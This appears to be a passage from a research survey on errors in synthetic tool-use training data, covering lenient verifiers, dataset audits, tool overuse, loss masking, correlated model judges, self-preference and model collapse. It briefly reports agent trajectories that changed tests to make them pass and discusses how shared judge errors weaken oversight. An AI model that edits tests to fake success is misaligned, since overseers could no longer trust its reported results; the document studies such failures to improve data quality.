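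Discarding tasks that the model never solves can favour tasks with lenient verifiers. DeepSeek-V3.2's filter keeps a task if the model solves it at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model truly solves 0.5% of the time has a 39% chance of passing this filter. If a lenient verifier raises the apparent success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 99.4%.

Few papers measure how often generated verifiers are wrong. *GLM-5* reports that over 90% of its generated software environments could be built, but an environment that builds can still contain a faulty test. The audits of Firefly and the Berkeley leaderboard give a rough idea of how common errors are. About a fifth of Firefly's stored answers, which determine the reward in training, lacked full support. EigenData reported faulty references or scoring in about two fifths of the leaderboard tasks it examined, and the leaderboard has had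 far more human attention than most training environments.

*CUA-Gym* cites a controlled comparison from ZeroGUI, an earlier system in which an image-reading model estimated whether a computer task had succeeded. The model accepted some failed attempts, which made reinforcement learning unstable. Replacing the model with a program prevents such errors only if the program checks everything the task requires.

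*AutoGym* (2026) tries to prevent mismatches between task and verifier by first creating a blueprint with the valid solutions and the criteria for success, then deriving the environment and the verifier from it. According to the paper, earlier systems typically write the task before establishing that the environment contains a valid solution that a program can check. AutoGym's approach keeps the parts consistent, but if the blueprint omits a requirement, such as making a payment, the verifier won't check for it.

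*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) instead tests each verifier on actual attempts. It collects six attempts per task, half of them with hints, from combinations of three models and six agent programs. An agent also judges the attempts, and its verdicts help identify verifiers that need revision. Because the judge is expensive, it runs only while the tasks are being built, and the revised verifier alone gives the reward during training. Six attempts will often miss a rare shortcut. If 5% of attempts skip the payment, the chance that at least one of the six skips it is only 26%.

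## Errors that remain in the data and their effect on trained models

Every check misses some errors, and fine-tuning trains the student model to imitate wrong examples as strongly as correct ones. The most detailed count of such errors covers ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, two datasets that ChatGPT generated in 2023.

### An audit of two early datasets

Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*, judged examples by six criteria, three for the request and three for the calls. The percentages are the shares of examples that failed:

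| Criterion | Example of a failure | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: the request gives the necessary details | The user asks about "a famous actor" without naming one | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence: the parts of the request belong together | The user wants details of NBA players and a Chuck Norris joke | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability: the tools can do what the user asks | The user wants a new email address, but the tools only list domains and fetch messages | 18.2% | 12.7% |
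| Parameter alignment: the values match the request | The call looks up San Francisco, but the user named no place | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Sufficiency: the calls cover the whole request | The user wants a video made from some images, but the call fetches trending videos | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality: no call is unnecessary | The user wants basketball news, and a second call fetches financial news | 45.1% | 15.9% |
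| At least one failure | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

(The examples for sufficiency and minimality come from the prompts for the automatic checks.)

ChatGPT checked 125,000 examples from ToolBench and 4,200 from ToolAlpaca. It caught 36% of the faulty requests when prompted to judge whether a request was specific enough, and 84% when prompted to extract each required value from the request and mark the missing ones.

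To test the six checks, the team labelled 50 examples from each dataset by hand. Together, the checks caught 95% of the faulty ToolBench examples and 90% of the faulty ToolAlpaca ones. Of the examples they flagged, 11% in ToolBench and 26% in ToolAlpaca were good.

Based on these accuracy figures, the team found faults in about 42 of the 50 ToolBench examples, which is consistent with the automatic count of 84.0%. The ToolAlpaca count is less certain because the hand-labelled sample was probably not typical. The checks flagged 35 of its 50 examples (70%), but only 44.8% of the whole dataset.

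Some of these faults are harmless. A joke tacked on to a basketball question makes an odd request, but the calls can still be correct. Wrong and missing values are more serious, although 37% of the warnings about them in the ToolBench sample were false alarms. The teacher was more likely to get a value wrong when the request was vague, because it had to fill in a value the user had not given.

Iskander and colleagues suggest two reasons why ToolBench did worse. It uses real services, whose documentation is often unclear, and its requests can need up to five calls. ToolAlpaca's documentation is cleaner, and its requests need only one or two calls.

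### Fewer but better examples

The team then tested whether the faults affected trained models by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different selections from ToolBench and a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on selections from ToolAlpaca. Besides the six criteria, it tried a second filter that scores each training example separately. The team showed the example to the model before fine-tuning, then had the model write calls for seven simple requests. The closer those calls were to the correct ones, the higher the example's score.

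The table shows the share of test requests that each trained model handled adequately, as judged by ChatGPT. The selections contain 10,000 examples from ToolBench or 2,000 from ToolAlpaca:

| Training data | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 35% | 48% |
| Lowest scores on the second filter | 24% | 48% |
| Highest scores on the second filter | 43% | 54% |
| Request meets its three criteria | 49% | 52% |
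| Request and calls meet all six criteria | 52% | 54% |
| All six criteria and a high score | 54% | 55% |
| Full original set (73,000 or 4,200 examples) | 45% | 56% |

On ToolBench, training on the best selection, about a seventh of the data, beat training on the full set. The nine-point gap is unlikely to be chance with 420 test requests. ToolAlpaca had only 100 test requests and a margin of error of about ten points either way, so its differences are weak evidence. The ToolBench result agrees with APIGen's test, in which adding rejected examples back lowered accuracy.

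Most of the gain came from removing bad requests. In ToolBench, 52.7% of examples passed the three request criteria, but only 16.0% passed all six. About 70% of the examples selected for good requests therefore still had calls that the checks flagged. Yet the model trained on them scored only three points lower than the one trained on examples that passed all six. Some of the flagged calls were false alarms, and an unnecessary call does not always spoil the result. The pass rate may also be too coarse to show the harm from bad calls, since it measures whether the final result was adequate.

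Even the best selection probably contained many faulty examples. The accuracy figures imply that only about five of the 50 hand-labelled ToolBench examples passed all six checks, and that two of those five were faulty. Five examples are too few for a reliable estimate, but when most of a dataset is faulty, many of the examples that pass a check can be faulty even if the check misses only 5% of the errors.

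### Whether newer datasets are better

Quality seems to have improved since 2023, but not in every dataset. In January 2026, *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reported a manual check of 100 examples each from ToolACE and APIGen on four of the six criteria, leaving out sufficiency and minimality. The average pass rate across the four was 90.2% for ToolACE and 79.7% for APIGen. For the older datasets, the automatic counts on the same criteria average 73% for ToolBench and 83% for ToolAlpaca.

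ToolACE is clearly better than ToolBench, while APIGen is about level with ToolAlpaca. Small differences mean little because people labelled the newer data and ChatGPT labelled the older data.

The share of examples with at least one fault cannot be lower than these average failure rates, so at least a tenth of the ToolACE sample and a fifth of the APIGen sample were faulty. APIGen's own team found faults in only 4.7% of its examples. The two audits probably applied different standards, since a call can match a request even when the request is vague or incoherent.

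Other recent audits also found errors in a substantial share of examples. About a fifth of the Firefly tasks that people inspected had answers that were not fully supported. The errors that Xu and colleagues found in *GENESISFUNC* were mostly in argument values, as in ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 150 synthetic programming tasks, in which 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong. The expected test outputs were wrong equally often, and 94% of those errors had the same cause, which a simple rule could detect. Reading a small sample can reveal a mistake that affects thousands of examples.

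### Guessing instead of asking

Some errors in the data become habits of the student. Suppose many training requests lack a required value, and the teacher guesses it in a share $q$ of them and asks the user in the rest. If the student guesses with probability $p$, its average loss on this choice is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. If the teacher guessed 90% of the time, fine-tuning pushes the student towards guessing 90% of the time. Deleting the guesses is not enough to prevent this. If every remaining example contains a call, the student has no examples of asking.

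*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) measured this habit. A model created two variants of requests with known correct calls. One left out a required value, so the right response was to ask for it. The other asked for something related that the tools could not do, so the right response was to say so. For each request, the tested model's choice was whichever of four responses it gave the highest probability: a call, a question to the user, an admission that it couldn't help, or a direct answer, which was always made up.

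The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on public tool-use datasets. It then tried two ways of adding examples of asking and declining. One added them to the fine-tuning data. The other used preference training, which shows the model a right and a wrong response to the same request and makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. The table shows how often each model chose to call a tool:

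| Request | Public data only | With added fine-tuning examples | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks a required value (1,062 requests) | 69% | 27% | 24% |
| No tool can fulfil it (1,295) | 41% | 22% | 8% |
| Complete, with a suitable tool (1,295) | 97% | 88% | 77% |

The added examples greatly reduced unwanted calls, but the model also made fewer of the calls it should have made. Ross and colleagues recommend preference training because it did not have this drawback on the Berkeley leaderboard. Accuracy there on user-contributed functions stayed about the same (62.2% before and 62.5% after), and irrelevance detection rose from 36.3% to 78.1%. On their own complete requests, however, correct calls fell by about 21 points. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate that drop, because a trained model tends to choose answers worded like those it has seen.

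Some larger models of the time chose a function call even more often when a request was missing a value. Llama 3.1 70B did so for 95% of these requests, compared with 34% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

Synthetic data also affects which value a student is likely to guess. In the January 2026 audit, 11 of 20 sampled currency values from ToolACE were "USD". A student trained on such data would probably fill in dollars for a customer who never mentioned a currency.

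Obvious mismatches between request and tool are easier to correct. In the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B passed 1.3% of the Berkeley irrelevance tests before training and 97.5% after training on an APIGen sample that included requests without calls. But the trained model passed 69.4% of the paper's own no-call requests, many of which lack a required value or come with tools that look relevant.

### Calls that are not needed

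A tool can fit the request and still be unnecessary. *SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as using a tool for something the model could do by itself. In one of its tests, two agent systems received 50 grade-school math problems that a model could solve without tools. They used tools anyway and took about ten times as long as the model alone.

Newer models still make unnecessary tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models made an average of 0.93 calls on simple questions and nearly the same number on complex ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers called tools 65% more often than other open models. One plausible reason is that rewarding only the final answer does not penalize extra calls.

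Telling a model to call tools less often is a poor remedy for unnecessary calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that such prompts also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them. Asking the model to reason before deciding whether to call a tool lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described the call it intended to make but never produced a valid one.

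None of these studies varied the number of redundant calls in the training data, so they don't show how much of the habit comes from imitation. The 45.1% of ToolBench examples flagged for unnecessary calls are a likely source for models trained on that dataset. A lack of examples in which the model makes no call may also contribute. *TOUMAII*, whose preference pairs include no such examples, reports that its trained model became better at making calls but less likely to refrain from making them.

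### Facts the student never had

An example can train a student to make things up even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the final answer to Mei Davis includes a promise that her refund will arrive in five days, but neither the policy nor any tool result gives a time. The teacher may have learned the figure in its earlier training. If the student never learned it, training on this example pushes it to state a number without support.

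*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested models that answered questions from memory, varying the share of training examples with facts the model did not already know. The model learned these examples more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism in which a model that has learned a new fact becomes more likely to write the answer in unrelated contexts too.

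These experiments did not involve tools, but the same risk probably applies to any final answer that goes beyond the tool results. The problem is easier to fix in tool use, because the developer can add a look-up that returns the refund period. The student then learns to copy the period from a result in its context. For the same reason, a check of the final answer should test whether the trajectory supports it, not only whether it is true.

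### Mistakes worth keeping

Mistakes can also be useful in training data, provided the student does not learn to repeat them. Suppose the assistant sends Mei Davis's return with the wrong item number, gets an error, looks up the order again and corrects the call. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to make the wrong call as well as to recover from it. Deleting the wrong call would mean the student no longer practices recovering. A developer can instead leave the call in the text and set its loss mask to 0, so that the student reads the mistake but trains only on the correction. *TOUMAII* includes such a recovery from Toucan, in a trajectory that had passed a filter for successful trajectories.

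Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, tested this kind of masking on software repair. A program searched the terminal output for error messages and masked the steps that had caused them. It did not mask steps that reproduced a bug or ran tests, because errors are a normal part of that work. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the trained models solved, with and without a curriculum that began with easier tasks:

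| Model | Curriculum | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | No | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | No | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | Yes | 50.4% | 52.6% |

The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a two-point difference is only ten tasks, and any one of these differences could be due to chance. But masking helped in all four comparisons. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) had already applied the same idea to simulated household, science and shopping tasks.

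Tao and colleagues also kept some trajectories that failed as a whole. They first removed about 500 low-quality successes, such as trajectories that changed the tests to make them pass, which raised the score from 40.4% to 41.0%. Adding 4,000 failed trajectories that found the right file but did not fix the bug then raised it to 42.2%. Both gains are small, but they suggest that a partial failure can be a better example than a success achieved by cheating.

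Failed attempts are especially valuable on tasks that the teacher rarely solves, because rejection sampling leaves few or no examples of those tasks. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks. In many failed attempts, GPT-4 had done something useful that the student did not do, such as opening the next page of results when every product on the first page was too expensive.

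The method finds these useful actions by restarting the student from several points along a failed GPT-4 trajectory. If the student succeeds from one of them, GPT-4's actions up to that point were probably helpful, and the method adds them to the training data with the student's successful ending. If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, GPT-4 probably made a mistake in between. The method then looks for a successful attempt from the later point, to give the student an example of recovering from the mistake. The trained model succeeded on 62% of tasks, compared with 53.6% for ordinary rejection sampling. The method needs an environment that can return to any earlier state, so it would be hard to use with live services.

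A developer can also change the request to match what the assistant did. If the assistant returned a red bottle instead of the blue one, the trajectory becomes a correct example when the request is changed to ask for the red one to be returned. *AgentHER* (2026) has a model write such a request from a failed trajectory. The tool results must support every fact the request implies, and two model judges must independently accept the trajectory as a success.

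Another approach is to label failures so that the student can distinguish them from successes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes an earlier method that marks failed trajectories with a prefix. Lan and colleagues object that this method treats every action in a failed trajectory as bad, including the useful ones.

Preference training avoids that problem when it compares single responses. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, it reduced calls without a suitable tool from 41% to 8%. The wrong responses used in preference training may work best when they are nearly right. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions had a greater effect than implausible ones. Training on correct answers alone did little to make the plausible wrong ones less likely.

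However, the labels must be accurate. *TOUMAII* treats a small model's call as wrong if it differs from the reference. In one pair, the only difference is "USD" instead of "usd", which would matter to a case-sensitive tool. In other pairs, the rejected call may be a valid alternative, or the reference itself may be wrong. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on Berkeley's user-contributed functions only from 76.54% to 77.55%, and lowered it on the expert-written functions from 87.04% to 86.81%.

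Masking also requires detecting the mistake. The program that Tao and colleagues used searches for error messages, but a call that looks up San Francisco when the user named no place does not produce one. To mask such a call, the developer would need a check for invented values, like the one in ToolACE.

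## Errors shared by the models that write, judge and test the data

Many checks rely on a language model that may make the same mistakes as the teacher. Suppose a flight-booking tool reads dates with the day first, but its schema doesn't specify the order. A customer asks to fly on April 3, and the teacher writes "04/03/2027". The tool accepts the value and books a flight for March 4. A judge that also puts the month first approves the example, and the student learns to write dates that way. If the same judge later scores the student, it misses the error again.

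### What a second judge adds

In the earlier calculation, a judge that caught 80% of the faulty examples and rejected 10% of the good ones left 40 of 200 faulty examples and 720 of 800 good ones, so 5.3% of the remaining examples were faulty. A second judge with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first one's, leaves 8 faulty and 648 good examples, which lowers the faulty share to 1.2%. But if the second judge misses the same faulty examples as the first, all 40 remain. Because it also discards another 72 good examples, the faulty share rises to 5.8%.

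Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. If each judge misses a share $m$ of the faulty examples, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, both miss a share

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $m=0.2$ and $\rho=0.21$, about 15 faulty examples remain and the error rate is 2.2%, nearly twice the rate for independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. That figure covers all their errors, so applying it to missed faults is only an illustration.

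Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for equally correlated judges gives the same figure:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21}\approx 3.5.$$

However many judges a developer adds, this value stays below $1/0.21$, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of the team's comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges as independent, ignoring their shared errors.

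### ChatGPT as author and examiner

ChatGPT, which wrote ToolBench's requests and solutions, also graded the model trained on them. The grading system, ToolEval, used ChatGPT to judge each attempt at least four times and took the majority verdict, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

To test ToolEval, Qin and colleagues had human experts label solutions to 300 requests per method. ToolEval agreed with them on 87.1% of pass-or-fail verdicts and on 80.3% of judgments about which of two solutions was better. The second figure may be hard to raise much, because the experts often disagreed with one another. But the student's reported lead over ChatGPT was only 1.9 points, while ToolEval and the experts differed on 12.9% of the pass-or-fail verdicts. The lead would disappear if a small part of those differences favoured the student, and the overall agreement rate doesn't show which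 model they favoured.

A later check was less favourable. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, had three people label a sample of the questions that such a judge must answer, and compared the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ToolEval, with those of a stronger model:

| Question | Sample size | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the tools fulfil the request? | 100 | 65% | 80% |
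| Does the answer fulfil the request? | 50 | 68% | 74% |
| Which of two solutions is better? | 50 | 56% | 78% |

Because the 68% comes from 50 questions, the true value could be anywhere from about 54% to 79%, still below the 87.1% that the ToolBench team reported.

Errors about whether a request was solvable had a large effect, because ToolEval normally passed any attempt at a request it had labelled impossible. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the same 200 requests three times with single attempts and three times with ToolBench's search method. ToolEval labelled 151 to 168 of the requests solvable when grading the single attempts, but only 116 to 132 when grading the searches. It graded 16 to 20 of the single attempts and 17 to 22 of the searches as having solved the request. The search method's pass rate was about 17 points higher on average, almost entirely because ToolEval passed more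 of its failures. The number of solved requests was low partly because more than half of the calls to ToolBench's tools no longer worked by 2024.

For their own benchmark, Guo and colleagues had models from three companies decide once which of 1,100 requests were solvable, leaving 765. GPT-4 Turbo then graded the answers. The search method kept its advantage, raising ChatGPT's pass rate from 46.6% to 63.0%. The student trained on ToolBench passed only 46.6% with search, so it now trailed ChatGPT by 16 points. The new judge may be one reason, but the benchmark also replaced broken tools with saved or simulated results. The evaluation was still circular, because GPT-4 Turbo simulated tools, helped select the requests and graded the answers.

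Iskander and colleagues had people repair the test requests instead. Of the 674 they inspected, 32.7% were unsolvable with the available tools, 27.6% lacked necessary details and 21.5% combined unrelated tasks. One request asked for classic films on YouTube and then for the latest versions of three programming languages, so the annotators changed the first part to a search for programming videos. They discarded 37.7% of the requests as too faulty to fix easily, which left 420 usable ones.

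In that study, ChatGPT wrote the training data, filtered it and scored the trained models, so some of the measured benefit of filtering could reflect ChatGPT's preferences. The hand-labelled examples are evidence that the filters work, but they don't show whether the scores are accurate.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) describes a newer, smaller and specialized judge for *StableToolBench*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 3,714 examples that three OpenAI models had labelled. It reached 88.3% accuracy against two human annotators, but on only 77 examples, so the true figure could be from about 79% to 94%. Its training labels probably contain any mistakes that the three OpenAI models share.

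### Judges that favour familiar text

A judge can also be biased towards its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and another, without being told which was its own. If two models applied the same standard, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries would add up to 100% (for example, 60% and 40%). The total was higher for every pair of models.

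Models seem to prefer their own text partly because they recognize it. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and the other two models exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. The better a model recognized its own text, the more strongly it preferred it. Swapping the labels that named the author also reversed both GPT models' preferences on one of the two sets of articles, but had no clear effect on the other.

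However, reversing the order of the two summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders to correct for this. They tested only summaries, and they cite an earlier study of question answering in which GPT-4 was less biased than GPT-3.5, the reverse of their own result.

Self-preference matters most when a pipeline mixes examples from several teachers and one of them is also the judge, because it would tend to keep its own examples more often. If a single model wrote all the candidates, the bias favors them all equally, and mistakes shared by the writer and the judge are the greater danger.

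The preference extends to students. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the students against one another. Let $w_{ii}$ be the win rate that teacher $i$ gives its own student, and $w_{ij}$ the win rate that teacher $j$ gives the same student. The bias for that student is

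$$\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i},\qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2},$$

and the preference leakage score is the average over the two students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student model, it was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, that would mean each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins, and the other teacher gave that student about 38%.

The team then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

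| Relation between data writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score only measures how two judges differ, so a low score doesn't prove that either judge is fair. GPT-4o and Llama had a score of −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with the other, although each was judging a student trained on its own answers. If both judges rate the same style highly, they may overrate both students and the score will still be near zero. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the judge would then change little.

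Style explains much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified with 82.4% accuracy which of the three students had written an answer. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming. It grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data. The bias score was 5.2% after preference training and 23.6% after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not test tool use, but the pattern suggests that style matters little when a program compares a call with accepted values. Style could matter more when a model grades a whole conversation against a rubric, as in Kimi K2's pipeline.

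### Similar mistakes across companies

Developers often choose a judge from a different company than the teacher to make shared errors less likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same errors. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

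Shared origins explain only part of this agreement. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company was associated with 2 more points of agreement. If both models were also one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8, while the same difference in accuracy added 5. A model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

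Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

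Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models, especially related ones, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. A pipeline with a judge weaker than its teacher could therefore discard good examples, probably on the hardest tasks.

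Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they used more reasoning. Possible causes include overly literal reading, conventions that the criteria leave unstated and similar training, but the data were not enough to tell these apart. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible judgments on cases where the human raters disagreed.

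### Training on the benchmark's own tools

A benchmark can overstate progress even without a model judge if the training data resembles it too closely. For *GENESISFUNC*, which uses tools from the Berkeley leaderboard's test set, Xu and colleagues wrote new requests and values and used none of the test questions, and they describe the leaderboard as a test on familiar tools. They also tested on two benchmarks whose tools were not in the training data:

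| Test | Tools used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, expert-written functions | Yes | 88.60% | 93.31% |
| Berkeley, user-contributed functions | Yes | 77.79% | 83.78% |
| API-Bank | No | 55.56% | 64.79% |
| ACEBench | No | 70.79% | 78.64% |

The model gained at least as many points on the unfamiliar tools, although it also had more room to improve there. Familiarity therefore can't explain most of the benefit. Adding ACEBench's own tools to the training data raised the ACEBench score by only about 3 more points, which is a rough estimate of how much familiarity helps.

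On the Berkeley leaderboard, the GENESISFUNC model beat a ToolACE model of the same size by 2.3 points on the expert-written functions and 3.1 on the user-contributed ones. Familiarity might account for leads of about that size. The GENESISFUNC model's 8.6-point lead on API-Bank is stronger evidence that its data is better.

APIGen overlaps with the leaderboard more loosely. Liu and colleagues modelled its four types of request on the leaderboard's categories and drew on the leaderboard's executable tests when choosing their 134 Python functions. One type requires the model to write several calls in a single response, such as one for the weather in Palo Alto and one for the weather in Paris. The team then tested its models on the same leaderboard, where the larger one ranked sixth, ahead of GPT-4o. The ranking shows that the model learned these formats well, but it is weaker evidence of how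 the model handles tasks in which each call depends on the previous result.

A developer who uses a benchmark as a template can also copy its faults into the training data, such as the faulty schemas that EigenData's audit found in Berkeley tools. Reference solutions written by a model can also contain errors. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) notes that ToolBench's only reference for each task was a GPT-3.5 solution that included irrelevant tools, so three experts had to select the correct ones again. A student model that had copied GPT-3.5's unnecessary calls would match the original references better than one that avoided them.

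### Breaking the circle

Execution helps because a database processes calls without relying on a language model's assumptions. In the flight example, a program could compare the booked date with April 3 and detect the error. But the expected date must come from a source other than the teacher's call. If the pipeline runs the teacher's call and saves the resulting database as the correct outcome, the test will accept March 4 and reject a student's booking for April 3.

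Researchers leave some tools out of the training data to test whether the student can use tools it hasn't seen. Qin and colleagues reported pass rates of 57.0% for new requests with familiar tools, 61.0% for new tools in familiar categories, and 62.0% for tools in new categories. Guo and colleagues' version of the test also shows no drop on unfamiliar tools, with pass rates of 44.5%, 48.9% and 49.6% for the same three groups. However, ChatGPT wrote the requests in all three groups, so the test doesn't measure how well the student handles requests from other writers.

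APIBench is a more independent test because another team supplied its tools and requests, and a program compares calls with accepted answers. Given the correct tool's documentation, the ToolBench student scored between 85.9% and 88.8% on APIBench's three parts. Gorilla, a model trained on APIBench's own data, scored between 89.3% and 94.2%. The student had clearly learned something that carried over to APIBench, at least for writing a call once it had the right documentation.

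A judge from another model family is still worth using, especially if people first measure which errors it shares with the teacher. But choosing a judge only to reduce bias can make the judgments less accurate. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 showed little preference for students of GPT-4o, but it was right on only 56% of Guo and colleagues' comparisons between tool-use solutions.

Human labels can also correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers in which one came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 points. With a prompt meant to reduce the bias, the gap was 18.3 points. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate the judges' accuracy, find their shared errors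 and choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

For this purpose, people need to inspect a random sample of the accepted examples, not just those that a judge has flagged. GENESISFUNC's reviewers would never see a mistake that passed the rules and that both GPT-4o and the teacher, Gemini, accepted. A sample of 400 accepted examples would contain about 21 faulty ones at an error rate of 5.3% and about 5 at 1.2%, a large enough difference to show whether a second judge had helped. Reviewing the sample would take about 27 hours at the four minutes per conversation that GENESISFUNC's reviewers needed.

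## Repeated training on model-generated data

When a student model writes the next round of training data, missed errors can spread, and rare but correct examples can drop out by chance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this decline over repeated rounds "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse a model loses the rare cases, and by late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

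### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error. Sampling error arises because any finite dataset leaves some things out. Error from limited capacity arises when the model cannot represent the data exactly, as when a curve with one peak has to fit data with two. Error from imperfect learning arises when training misses the best fit the model could represent. More capacity can help, but it can also hurt because a more flexible model fits the noise in its data more closely.

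Sampling error alone can cause collapse. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 customer requests, three of which ask for a refund to an expired card. A model learns the exact share of each kind of request and writes 1,000 new ones, which become the next model's only training data. The chance that none mentions an expired card is $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. If that happens, no later model will write such a request. After ten rounds, the chance that expired-card requests have vanished is about 60%, whereas a kind that starts at 30% of the requests is almost certain to survive.

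If the process runs long enough, only one kind of request remains, but this takes far longer than the loss of rare cases. With 1,000 requests per round and two equally common kinds, one of them disappears after about 1,400 rounds on average.

### Refitting a normal distribution

The same loss appears when the data are numbers. Take 100 samples from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable), draw 100 samples from that one, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures the spread around the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. After $t$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the expected variance is

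$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2.$$

With 100 samples, the average variance shrinks by 1% a round and reaches $0.99^{100}$, or 37% of the original, after 100 rounds. Most runs end below this average, with a median of about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up.

A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance constant, but the median variance still falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues proved that with this correction and a fixed sample size, the variance eventually shrinks to zero and the fitted distribution drifts ever further from the original.

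Larger samples slow model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the model's parameters as a random walk, and finds that collapse is avoidable if the sample size grows quickly enough from round to round. The sample size has to grow faster if the estimates are biased, as the maximum-likelihood estimate of variance is.

A small amount of original data helps too. If 10 of every 100 samples come from the original distribution, the expected maximum-likelihood variance levels off at about 95% of its starting value instead of falling towards zero.

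### The experiment with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model was then given each block of 64 tokens in the training set and generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another, for nine rounds in all.

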